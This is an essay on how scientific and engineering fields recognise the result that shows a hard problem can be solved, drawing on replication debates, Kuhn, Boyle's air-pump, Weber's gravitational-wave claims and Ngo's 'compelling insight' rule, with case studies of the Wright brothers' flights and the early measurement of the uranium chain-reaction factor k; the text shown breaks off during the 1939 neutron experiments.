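# How a field recognises the result that shows a hard technical problem can be solved

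## What it takes to show that a hard problem can be solved

Researchers often have to judge whether a hard technical problem is within reach before anyone has solved it. Funders, students and rival laboratories make the same judgement, usually from a single result, such as a short flight, a strange instrument reading or a high score in a contest. A breakthrough is a result that rightly and substantially raises a field's estimate of its chances of solving the problem. Many other results raise that estimate for a few months, then turn out to be wrong, or correct but irrelevant to whether the problem can be solved. Historians and sociologists have studied how fields tell the difference, and scientists who had to judge a startling manuscript quickly have considered the same question less formally.

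Three words blur together in these judgements, and a jigsaw puzzle separates them. A puzzle is *solved* when the finished picture lies on the table. A new puzzle, still sealed, with its picture on the lid, is *solvable*: nobody has put it together, but anyone can foresee the method and roughly how many evenings it will take. Now take a bag of loose pieces from a jumble sale. Nothing rules out that they make a complete picture, so a solution is *possible in principle*, but some pieces may be missing or come from another box, and no one can say whether a month of evenings would be enough. If a neighbour produces a photograph of the same pieces fully assembled, that is an existence proof: one working instance, which shows that a solution exists but not that it comes cheaply, reliably or in general. (The neighbour may have spent ten years on it.)

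The usual technical word for a solvable problem is "tractable", meaning that a field can solve it with methods and effort it can foresee, even if it has not yet done so. A problem can be solvable in principle for centuries before it becomes tractable. The *Nautilus* article *In Mathematics, It Often Takes a Good Map to Find Answers* gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci's "aerial screw", a sketch of something like a helicopter. The ideas were sound, but the machine was too heavy to fly, and nobody in the fifteenth century had the technology to change that.

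### Six criteria

People who argue over a claimed breakthrough tend to appeal to the same few criteria. The best known is replication, in which an independent group obtains the same result with its own equipment, materials or data. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, distinguish three grades of it. A finding is reproducible if others get it from the same methods and data, replicable if they get it from the same methods and new data, and conceptually replicable if different methods and data also lead to it. They report that early attempts to repeat published preclinical results in biomedicine succeeded only 10 to 25 percent of the time. A successful replication can also mislead, because groups that share techniques, data and staff are likely to share mistakes. Confirmation from close colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than confirmation from an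 unconnected group.

A long run of confirmations can support a false theory. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler, 2017) describes the nineteenth-century belief that the noise of battle brings on rain. A survey asked officers of the American Civil War whether they could recall a battle with rain soon after it, and enough of them could to fill a book. Nobody asked about the battles that stayed dry. Congress eventually paid for a trial in Texas, where cannon fire did not bring rain.

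A result is general if it holds in cases other than those used to develop or demonstrate it. Curing one strain of mouse does not show that a drug works generally, however many laboratories repeat the cure in that strain. Shiffrin and colleagues remark that an effect valid in only one exact context is not usually useful or important.

The claimant must demonstrate the result under conditions they do not control. An inventor who picks the day, the route and the audience can hide a good deal, even without meaning to. In a blind test, contestants work on cases whose answers they have not seen. An adaptive test is much harsher, because somebody studies the particular method and designs cases to make it fail. A method can do well on ordinary unseen cases and still fail on these.

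Some problems have a threshold quantity, a measurable number that settles whether something works when it crosses a known value. For example, a hull floats if it can displace its own weight in water before the sea comes over the side. The field has to set the value before seeing the measurements, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that the measurements pass. The field also needs a theory that links the number to the outcome, so a test score of 90 percent counts as a threshold only if someone can say what happens at 90 that does not happen at 89.

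An explanation is an account of why the result works that is good enough to predict where it will work next and where it will stop working. Lastly, a visible path is a series of foreseeable steps from the current result to the full problem. Mathematicians rely heavily on this. James Maynard of Oxford told Nautilus that techniques can carry over between linked problems, and the article compares this to someone who has built a table and can reasonably expect to manage a chair. Sometimes the path is visible before anyone can complete the steps. The Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shapes that are equivalent to a three-dimensional sphere, had resisted mathematicians for most of a century when William Thurston placed it in a broader theory in the early 1980s, and Grigori Perelman proved it in 2003.

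Not knowing how to solve a problem is weaker evidence than it seems that the problem can't yet be solved. Many mathematicians believed that proving the Schinzel-Zassenhaus conjecture, a statement about polynomials, would require new techniques, until Vesselin Dimitrov proved it by combining techniques more than forty years old. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Nautilus that mathematicians sometimes dismiss a problem as out of reach too quickly, because the subject is hard and people overlook things.

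### How fields decide in practice

The criteria describe how researchers in a field would like to decide, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn doubted that they could decide this way when the decision matters most. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he gave concrete achievements a more central place than rules of method. He argued that scientists gather around an achievement that is unprecedented enough to attract lasting adherents and open-ended enough to leave them problems to work on. Kuhn called such an achievement a paradigm, and later used "exemplar" for the model solutions that scientists learn to imitate. In one chain of exemplars from early mechanics, each scientist solved a new problem by treating it like one already solved. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another. Christiaan Huygens then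 treated a solid pendulum as a collection of tiny Galilean pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water leaving a tank as a pendulum of Huygens's kind.

A field also uses exemplars in this sense to judge which problems it may assume have solutions. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives the example of a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes. Even the most ingenious person may be unable to solve it, so it cannot test anyone's skill. Kuhn thought pressing problems, such as curing cancer, were often like this.

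Kuhn wrote, however, that the success of a new paradigm is at the start "largely a promise". Until Kepler, the Copernican system barely improved on Ptolemy's predictions of planetary positions. Lavoisier's first version of the oxygen theory could not account for the new gases that chemists kept finding. Foucault's pendulum made the Earth's rotation visible long after astronomers had stopped arguing about it. People who adopt a new approach early therefore act on faith, and Kuhn conceded that those who do so on aesthetic grounds alone are often misled. His examples are theories, and the argument is weaker for machines, because a single working machine can exist before anyone has to take the approach on faith, but expecting that machine to lead to a general solution still requires faith.

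Someone who builds a working machine still has to convince people who never see it. Robert Boyle faced this difficulty in the 1660s with his air-pump, which drew the air out of a glass globe of about thirty quarts. The globe cracked, the seals leaked, and hardly anyone else had such a device. Boyle held that an experience witnessed by only one man could not establish a matter of fact. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of their book on Boyle and his critic Thomas Hobbes, show how he multiplied the witnesses. He performed experiments in company and printed the names of the most respectable observers, among them the Oxford professors Wallis and Ward and the young Christopher Wren. He also published instructions so that readers could repeat the trials, but more than eight years later he admitted that few had succeeded, and by the mid-1670s he despaired of it. His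 results gained acceptance through a technique that Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, called virtual witnessing. Boyle described his trials, including the failures, in such detail and with such exact engravings of the pump that a reader could picture the scene and feel no need to repeat it. Hobbes was not persuaded, and maintained that the globe leaked and had been full all along. Much of what a field counts as confirmed rests on trust in detailed reports, which is reasonable only as long as the reporters are trustworthy.

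Replication has a deeper problem when nobody yet knows the right answer. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves using heavy aluminium bars built to ring as a wave passed through. Other groups built bars and saw nothing convincing. The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute and concluded that the negative results could not settle it by themselves. In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) pointed out that a scientist in Weber's position can always answer that the other side did the experiment badly. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has exercised it properly is that they get the right result, which is exactly what is in dispute in a controversy. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether it ought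 to be detecting waves. Collins named this circle the experimenter's regress.

Yet the argument did end. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) recalls interviewing scientists across North America in 1972 and returning in 1975 to ask why they had changed their minds. By then no one believed Weber, who never changed his own mind and died in 2000. According to Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, the published failures to detect waves were inconclusive, because a bar that detected nothing could mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter's technique was poor. Then the physicist Richard Garwin stated in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others began to write in the same way.

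The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that the critics had better grounds than this suggests. For example, they had fed pulses of known energy into their bars and checked that the bars responded. Collins replied that he had never called the critics irrational or said that replication was impossible. Calibration of this kind does make the reasoning less circular, provided that the artificial pulse is enough like a real wave. The field was right to reject Weber's claim, and it kept trying to detect gravitational waves. When physicists succeeded in 2015, the signals were far too weak for his bars to have registered.

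Every test requires a judgement like the one about whether an artificial pulse is enough like a real wave. Trevor Pinch, another sociologist, argued that a test always stands in for use under other conditions, so anyone who draws a conclusion from it has to decide that the two are similar in the respects that matter. Donald MacKenzie found a long dispute about this similarity over American nuclear missiles. The Air Force fired test missiles from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and worked out their accuracy from where they landed. Sceptics answered that the figures might not apply in a war, when the missiles would fly over the Arctic without the special preparation that a test launch receives. Nobody could run a test under those conditions.

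An experimenter can also close the gap between the test and the world by making the world resemble the test. Duede and Evans, following the sociologist Bruno Latour, note that Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked on French farms, but that only farms able to keep to laboratory standards of cleanliness counted as demonstrating it. They consider this acceptable for a technology, whose makers need only reproduce its performance, but not for a scientific claim that is meant to hold in general.

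### The compelling insight

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, offered a rule of thumb that can help someone judge a new claim soon after it appears. He wrote that whoever has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the key insight behind it in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners should quickly agree that the idea is of the right type, one that would be a big insight if it were true, even if they take longer to agree that it solves the problem. His examples included the ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, as well as the central ideas of Darwin, Newton and Shannon. Ngo wanted the rule for judging proposals in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers.

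He drew support from a checklist by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, circulated a 103-page proof that P does not equal NP. P is, roughly, the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP the set whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether the two sets are the same was, according to MIT News' *3 questions*, the most important outstanding question in computer science. Aaronson bet $200,000 against the proof after little more than a glance at it, and within days other researchers had found fatal flaws. His checklist, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, then explained why he had been so confident.

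Two of Aaronson's warning signs matter most to Ngo. One is that the paper lacks a coherent overview of how it gets past the barriers that defeated earlier attempts. The other is that the author cannot immediately say why the argument fails for 2SAT, a logic problem that resembles some of the hardest problems in NP but that computers can solve quickly. An argument that implies 2SAT is also hard must be wrong. This is a good test of explanations in general, because someone who understands why a method works can usually say where it stops working. Another sign is a lack of intermediate results. Aaronson thought P versus NP was dozens of steps beyond anything anyone could then prove, so he expected a real proof to yield some weaker new results along the way and distrusted one that didn't.

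Experts may not always recognise the right type of idea, since even informed people can disagree about whether a real breakthrough contains an insight. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), Aaronson warned against papers whose techniques seem too weak for the result they claim. A reader commented that a celebrated and correct paper, which gave a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, would have failed three of the ten tests. Aaronson disagreed, saying that on first reading he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had thought of it sooner.

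Ngo himself gave the best counterexample to his rule, the Turing machine. Alan Turing's imaginary device reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions, and it is the foundation of computer science. Someone who heard the whole construction explained in the 1930s could still reasonably have wondered whether it was important or just a complicated mess, especially before anyone had worked out how to make it factor a number or had proved theorems about universal machines. Quantum mechanics may be another case, since physicists at first regarded quantisation as a hack to make the equations work.

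Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, replied that the rule works only in hindsight. He said Ngo had judged Darwin and Einstein by their matured theories and Turing by his first sketch. Shimi argued that each of these histories, traced back far enough, includes a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea at the time. Galileo even had to change what "rest" and "motion" meant before anyone could find his insight compelling. Shimi had already made the general case in Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, which describes Einstein as building on a long series of unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics with electromagnetism. Ngo answered that he had not meant the mature theories. He said the big insights came first and then needed months or years of development, or decades in Darwin's case.

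A third participant brought the two sides closer by separating two uses of the rule. It has merit for judging claimed breakthroughs, because a solution that simply emerges from a mass of partial work, with no compelling explanation even afterwards, deserves suspicion. But using it to choose which half-formed ideas to pursue would eliminate many that later turn out to matter. This distinction does not answer another commenter's objection that engineers solved the hard problem of spaceflight without any special insight, by improving and combining many components. Progress from vacuum tubes to modern chips came the same way. It is a mistake to look for a single decisive component in problems like these. The rule therefore suits mathematics and fundamental theory better than engineering, and anyone who applies it has to know beforehand which sort of problem they face.

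### Two ways to be wrong

A field can believe a false breakthrough or dismiss a real one. The standard warnings are cold fusion, the 1989 claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature, and the Wright brothers, whose flights few people believed for years. Aaronson, who is sent claimed breakthroughs, worried that too much doubt could make him the reactionary who failed to recognise the next Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian genius, and that too much belief could leave him proofreading cranks' work all his life. Even a serious mathematician's mistaken claim can take up experts' time. The paper that prompted Aaronson's 2008 list wrongly claimed a fast way to decide whether two networks have the same structure, and László Babai, a leading expert on that question, put all his other work aside to study it.

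A stricter standard of evidence accepts fewer false claims but also rejects more real ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a field receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are real. A lenient standard that passes 90 percent of the real claims and 10 percent of the false ones would accept 18 real breakthroughs and 98 false ones, so an accepted claim would have about a 16 percent chance of being true. A strict standard that passes 60 percent of the real claims and 1 percent of the false ones would accept 12 real breakthroughs and about 10 false ones. That raises the chance to about 55 percent, but the field would reject eight real breakthroughs instead of two. To reduce both kinds of error, the field needs evidence that better distinguishes true claims from false ones.

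Such evidence takes time and can mislead. In the 1820s Laplace knew from theory that the atmosphere should have tides, as the sea does, and he searched for them in decades of barometer readings from the Paris Observatory. He found none, although Shiffrin and colleagues stress that he had an unusually large amount of data and a clever design. The atmosphere does have tides, but they are very hard to detect from Paris.

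Waiting has another drawback, because somebody has to believe in an idea early enough to produce the evidence that would persuade everyone else. Kuhn argued that if all scientists embraced each new theory, science would cease, since most proposals prove wrong, and that if none ever took the risk, there would be few or no revolutions. He thought that fields cope through disagreement. Scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but weigh them differently, so a few take up the new idea while most hold back, which spreads the community's risk without anyone planning it. This works best where a wrong choice harms only the person who makes it. A theorist can spend ten years on a wrong idea with little harm to anyone else, but an engineer who opens a bridge based on one endangers the people who use it.

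## Powered flight, 1901 to 1908: a real result that few believed

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. By October 1905 they could keep one in the air for more than half an hour. Most newspapers, governments and rival inventors doubted them until 1908. Some of these sceptics were as foolish as the story usually makes them, but the evidence was thin at first, and by the time it was strong the brothers had stopped flying and put the machine away.

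### The glider that would not lift

Attempts at flight had a poor record when the Wrights began their work. Wright and Wright (1908) recalled in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* that Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a flying machine and given up, that Clément Ader had failed with French government money, and that the glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in their experiments. They wrote that the public classed anyone who still believed in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

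The brothers began with gliders, testing them on the windy sand hills near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They designed their 1901 glider from published tables. According to NASA, they expected it to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, with the wings tilted at 5 degrees. The glider could barely lift itself, and only at a much steeper tilt. The brothers measured a third of the lift they had predicted.

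Wilbur took this badly. Accepting a gold medal in Paris in November 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The remark now appears in collections such as Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, alongside Lord Kelvin's 1895 statement that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. The figure of fifty years comes from that speech, given seven years after the event, and other recollections differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* includes one in which Wilbur predicted only that flight "would not be within our lifetime", and Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years. In every version, one of the two people closest to a solution thought it was far away about two years before he flew.

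### The wind tunnel

Designers of the period calculated lift from this equation:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the speed through the air in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force of the air on one square foot of flat plate facing it at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, C, is the portion of that force that a given wing turns into lift at a given tilt. According to NASA, published values of k at the time ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. Lilienthal had used 0.005, and the Wrights did too until their gliders performed worse than expected. They then used their own flights to calculate a value of about 0.0033, close to the modern figure of 0.00326.

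The machine of December 1903 shows how much this mattered. Its wings had an area of about 510 square feet. Orville Wright, in *How We Made The First Flight*, put its airspeed at a little over 45 feet per second, or about 31 miles per hour, so 30 is a fair round figure. Take 0.5 for C, purely as an illustration:

- with k = 0.005, L = 0.005 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 1,148 pounds
- with k = 0.0033, L = 0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.5 ≈ 757 pounds

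The loaded machine weighed about 750 pounds. The brothers had planned for 600, including the pilot, and added 150 when the engine proved stronger than they expected. With the better value of k, the calculated lift at 30 miles per hour is 757 pounds, just enough to keep the machine up. A designer who trusted the old value would have expected almost 400 pounds of spare lift. The close match between 757 and 750 is partly luck, because C changes whenever the pilot tilts the wing. But the old k overstates the lift by half for any wing at any speed, whatever the value of C. A designer who used it to size the wings of a 750-pound machine would have built about 333 square feet, enough to lift only 495 pounds.

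The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* credits the better k to the glider trials of 1901, not to the wind tunnel. Correcting k explains only part of that year's failure. It lowers the predicted lift to two thirds of the old figure, but the glider had produced only one third. The rest of the error had to be in C, and in the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel to measure it. They compared the lift of small model wings with the drag of a flat plate, and tabulated nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. Lilienthal's values turned out to be right for his own wings, which were short and had a curved outline, but wrong for the long, narrow rectangular wings that the Wrights were building.

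The brothers measured more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which looked absurd and contradicted every earlier measurement. They almost blamed their instrument, but then tested the result by fixing two plates to a weather vane at 80 degrees to each other. If their tables were right, the vane could not point steadily into the wind, because any small swing would put more pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the pointer further round. The vane swung away from the wind as the tables predicted.

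In the autumn of 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly a thousand flights in a glider designed from the new tables, some of them longer than 600 feet. They could then calculate how light and how powerful an engine had to be before they built one. They also designed their propellers from theory, treating them as wings that travel in a spiral. The propellers turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

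The wind tunnel work can be called the decisive result because it made flight tractable, letting the Wright brothers predict most of what their remaining work would achieve. They wrote in 1908 that their laboratory results "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible". The other candidate is their system of control. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture of 1901, Wilbur Wright treated wings and engines as partly solved and balance and steering as the remaining difficulty. The brothers' patent covered only their system of control, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly*. The tunnel work has the better claim to have made the first flight possible, though control was more important to nearly everything useful that followed. The tunnel results could persuade few people at the time, because the brothers still had not published their tables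 in 1908. French experimenters built gliders based on the Wrights' designs but did not repeat the research on lift and drag, and *The Prize Patrol*, a history of the French efforts, describes their success as limited.

### From twelve seconds to thirty-eight minutes

The best-known attempt of 1903 was by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. In 1896 he had repeatedly flown an unmanned steam-powered model about 3,000 feet. With War Department money he built a version to carry a man, the Aerodrome. His team launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. Soon after the first crash, a New York Times editorial suggested that a machine that really flew might take one to ten million years to develop, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*. The astronomer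 Simon Newcomb argued the same month that an aviator who slowed down would fall. Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, thought such articles convinced editors that flight was impossible.

The failure of the best-funded attempt should make anyone a little less confident that the problem can be solved, but it is weak evidence against a different method. The Wrights had spent three years on gliders because they thought it wasteful to mount costly machinery on wings that nobody had learned to control.

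On 17 December, nine days after Langley's second failure, the Wright brothers made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk. Orville's first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet of ground against a wind of more than 20 miles per hour. Wilbur made the last and longest, 852 feet in 59 seconds. Then a gust rolled the machine over and wrecked it. The brothers had invited everyone within five or six miles, and five people came. They were strict about what counted as a flight. They did not count Wilbur's three and a half seconds in the air three days earlier, because he had started on a slope and landed well below his starting point.

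A sympathetic neighbour believed that the Wright brothers had flown, but thought that the Carolina winds had helped and that the brothers could not do it anywhere else. This was a fair objection, because the 1903 flights lasted less than two minutes in total and showed only that powered flight was possible.

The brothers carried on at Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, and in May 1904 they invited the press. About a dozen reporters watched the machine run off the end of its track without rising, because the wind had dropped and the engine was misfiring. In a second trial it hopped 60 feet by the brothers' account and 25 by a reporter's. The reporters gave up and missed the first full circle, which Wilbur flew on 20 September. Amos Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, saw it and in January 1905 printed the first eyewitness account of a flight. The longest flight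 of 1904 lasted just over five minutes.

The machine still sometimes failed to level out after a turn, which was dangerous. On 28 September 1905 Orville was sliding towards a thorn tree when he pointed the nose down to reach the ground, and the wings came level. The lower wing had been moving too slowly to lift properly, and the extra speed corrected this. A week later, on 5 October, Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes and 3 seconds, circling the pasture until the fuel ran out. People began to arrive with cameras, so the brothers stopped, and neither flew again until May 1908.

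### Fliers or liars

The brothers had first offered their machine to the US Army in January 1905. The correspondence appears in Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, an online text of Kelly's biography. The Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it could not pay for the development of flying machines, which the Wrights had not asked it to do. In October they offered a machine that the Army would not have to accept until it had made a trial flight of at least 25 miles, and the Board replied with the same paragraph. They then asked what performance the Army would require. The Board answered that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until someone produced a machine shown to fly level with an operator aboard, and it sent nobody to Dayton.

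The British War Office behaved more sensibly and asked if its attaché, Colonel Foster, could watch a flight. The brothers said the season was over but he could talk to witnesses. Foster replied that the War Office already had many descriptions from supposed witnesses and wanted him to see for himself. The Wrights asked for no money in advance, but they would not fly for him until a sale was ready to close, because they thought that flight, though very hard to invent, might be easy to steal. Each side waited for the other, and in December 1906 the British declined to buy.

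A member of the Aéro-Club in Paris asked Henry Weaver, a relative in Ohio, to investigate. Weaver went to Dayton in December 1905, questioned the neighbours, and came away convinced. One of them, a farmer, had watched the machine go round the field until he thought it would never stop. The club discussed Weaver's report late into the night, but Kelly found that nearly all the members remained sceptical. In February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald declared that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars".

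*Scientific American* had made the best argument for doubt a month earlier, in an article that *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (Van Hare, 2016) quotes at length. It argued that newspapers would have noticed such flights near a fairly large town, because American reporters would get the story even if they were shut out. But reporters in Dayton weren't looking. Passengers on the trolley line beside the pasture used to call at the Dayton Daily News to ask why it printed nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. So the magazine's doubt rested partly on the silence of local papers that didn't believe in the flights either. The magazine then sent questions to seventeen witnesses whom the brothers had named, received eleven replies, and treated the flights as fact in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (April 1906).

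Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian already famous in Paris for steering an airship round the Eiffel Tower, had no trouble being believed. He flew a powered aeroplane there for about 60 metres on 23 October 1906, and for 220 metres in about 21 seconds on 12 November. Wilbur Wright had flown more than 170 times that distance a year earlier, and in circles. But Santos-Dumont flew in front of a crowd and officials of the Aéro-Club, for prizes whose distances the organisers had fixed beforehand, so nobody had to take his word for what he had done. Much of Europe hailed him as the first man to fly an aeroplane.

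### Two minutes at Le Mans

In December 1907 the US Army published the requirements that it had earlier declined to set. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Specification No. 486* (2002) reproduces them. The tests included an hour in the air with two men aboard and a speed of 40 miles per hour, and the Wright brothers agreed to a price of $25,000. They went back to Kitty Hawk in May 1908 to practise. Reporters hid in the pine woods for four days and watched them fly. *Scientific American* wrote that there could be ["no further doubt"](), but a leading magazine returned one reporter's article with the comment that it did not seem to qualify as either fact or fiction.

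Wilbur first flew in public on 8 August 1908, at Le Mans in France. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the Aéro-Club, was in the stand and felt certain the flight would fail, according to Dayton History Books. It lasted about two minutes. Wilbur banked steeply and turned under full control, whereas French pilots kept their wings level and skidded round, because they feared that tilting would make them crash. "We are as children compared with the Wrights," said René Gasnier, a French aviator. The flight persuaded people who had not been convinced by reports of a 38-minute flight, because the spectators included pilots who knew how hard it was to do what they saw. On 21 September Wilbur stayed up for 1 hour, 31 minutes and 25 seconds, when the French record, set two weeks earlier, was just under half an hour.

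Orville began the Army's trials at Fort Myer, near Washington, in September. Fewer than a thousand people came to the first flight, and President Roosevelt's son remembered them gasping in complete surprise. Within a week Orville had flown for more than an hour. On 17 September he crashed, and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. Langley's accidents had persuaded editors that flight was hopeless, but after so many successful flights, Orville's crash did not revive that doubt. The Army bought a Wright machine the following year.

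### Who ought to have believed them

Writers disagree about how far the brothers' secrecy was to blame. Kelly denied that they were secretive, since they flew in an open field beside a road and a railway and had invited the press. But he was their authorised biographer and relied heavily on Orville's memory, so his denial carries somewhat less weight. East Carolina University maintains that in 1904 and 1905 they deliberately avoided reporters and photographers, who might have discovered how they controlled the machine. In their own 1908 article, the brothers said they stopped flying in October 1905 because of the number of people coming to watch. Until then they had been easy to find, but they did not fly again for two and a half years. Wilbur did not think the delay risky. In a letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five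 years to solve the problem independently.

The Wrights also had few witnesses whose word others would trust. Octave Chanute, the engineer who received that letter, was a respected authority on gliders, but he saw only one powered flight, in October 1904. Most of the other witnesses were neighbours, farmers and lifeboatmen. Robert Boyle had good reason to name professors as witnesses to his experiments. A farmer could swear that the machine had gone round the field, but he could not say whether it was a new kind of machine or another airship. Several Dayton journalists never understood the difference either.

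Many inventors had also promised to fly and failed. The Board received so many proposals that the Army used a stock reply, and a reader in 1904 who had seen only a garbled report of a 59-second flight was right to be doubtful. By the end of 1905, however, the Wrights could name witnesses to a flight of 24 miles, and Weaver had needed only a short visit to satisfy himself. The British still had a reasonable case for doubt, since they asked to see the machine and the brothers refused. The Army's case was much weaker, because it could have accepted trials that cost it nothing unless the machine performed, and it declined even to say what it wanted to see.

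The Dayton editors had the least excuse for missing the story. Luther Beard, managing editor of the Dayton Journal, often rode home on the same trolley as the brothers after a day's flying. He told Kelly that he was always polite to them because he felt sorry for them. One afternoon he asked Orville whether they had stayed in the air for five minutes, as some schoolchildren had told him. Orville said they often did, and Beard concluded from his tone that it couldn't be news.

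## The nuclear chain reaction, 1939 to 1942: a question reduced to one number

The Wright brothers could calculate beforehand that their machine would lift, but few others had their tables, so most people had to wait for a flight. A generation later, the physicists who hoped to release the energy of the uranium nucleus were better placed, because they agreed early on which number would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself, and they learned to measure it with apparatus much too small to sustain one. By the time the first reactor ran, in December 1942, most of those who had followed the measurements expected it to succeed.

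### Fission and the number k

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones and release energy. This process, called fission, also releases two or three neutrons. If these neutrons split other nuclei, and the neutrons from those nuclei split still more, the result is a chain reaction, which continues without outside help.

Most of the new neutrons cause no further fission. Some escape through the surface, and the surrounding material absorbs others. Uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 percent of natural uranium, captures many without splitting. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, or isotope, that splits readily. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes after all these losses. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official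 American account of the bomb project, wrote that the project's "whole success or failure" depended on k.

Each round of fissions multiplies the number of neutrons by k, so n rounds, or generations, multiply it by k to the power n:

- with k = 0.87, after 50 generations: 0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00095, or about 0.1 percent of the starting neutrons
- with k = 1.0006, after 10,000 generations: 1.0006¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 403, or about 400 times the starting neutrons

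A chain reaction sustains itself only if k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, is at least one. This threshold follows from arithmetic, so nobody had to choose it. A reaction with a k of 0.99 dies out just as one with 0.87 does, only more slowly. Physicists in New York had reached 0.87 by the autumn of 1941, and the first working reactor had a k above one.

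### Moonshine and ten percent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he was speaking of the means and knowledge then available, a qualification that people who quote him often leave out. He was right on those terms, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing charged particles at them. Nuclei repel such particles, so nearly all of them missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

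Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. That same month Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons, but he did not know which element could sustain one. He looked for more than five years. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, because he could not make the process work. Within days of that letter, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found the first evidence of fission in uranium. Szilard heard about it in January and reinstated the patent.

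By then Szilard was in New York, as was Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, who had just moved from Italy to Columbia University. The best source for what Fermi thought of the chances of a chain reaction is Szilard's taped reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard feared a German bomb and asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi to keep the subject quiet. Rabi reported Fermi's answer as "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

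Popular versions blur what the ten percent referred to. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which retells the story to support an argument about AI, goes from Szilard's idea of 1933 to this exchange and has Rabi ask whether chain reactions were "the real deal". In Szilard's version, the conversation took place around the end of January 1939. Nobody had yet observed whether fission released neutrons, and ten percent was a reasonable guess at what an experiment would show. The story also relies on the memory of one man, speaking many years later about a colleague with whom he had often disagreed.

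### Counting neutrons

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium for an experiment that took an afternoon. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn placed the radium in a block of beryllium, which then gave off slow neutrons. They put uranium in the path of these neutrons and looked for fast ones, which could only have come from fission. They found them. Fermi's group at Columbia also detected the neutrons, using a completely different experimental design, and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same finding on 18 March. In April the Paris group estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, while the Columbia groups thought the number was nearer two. The modern figure is about 2.4.

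The finding that each fission yields more than one neutron changed more physicists' minds than anything that came later. Until then, a chain reaction might have been impossible in any arrangement of uranium. Now its possibility depended on how many neutrons were lost without causing another fission. Fermi later recalled that most physicists began to regard the chain reaction as a much more serious possibility. Three groups had reached the result within weeks of each other by different methods, which left little room for the kind of dispute that Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves would later provoke.

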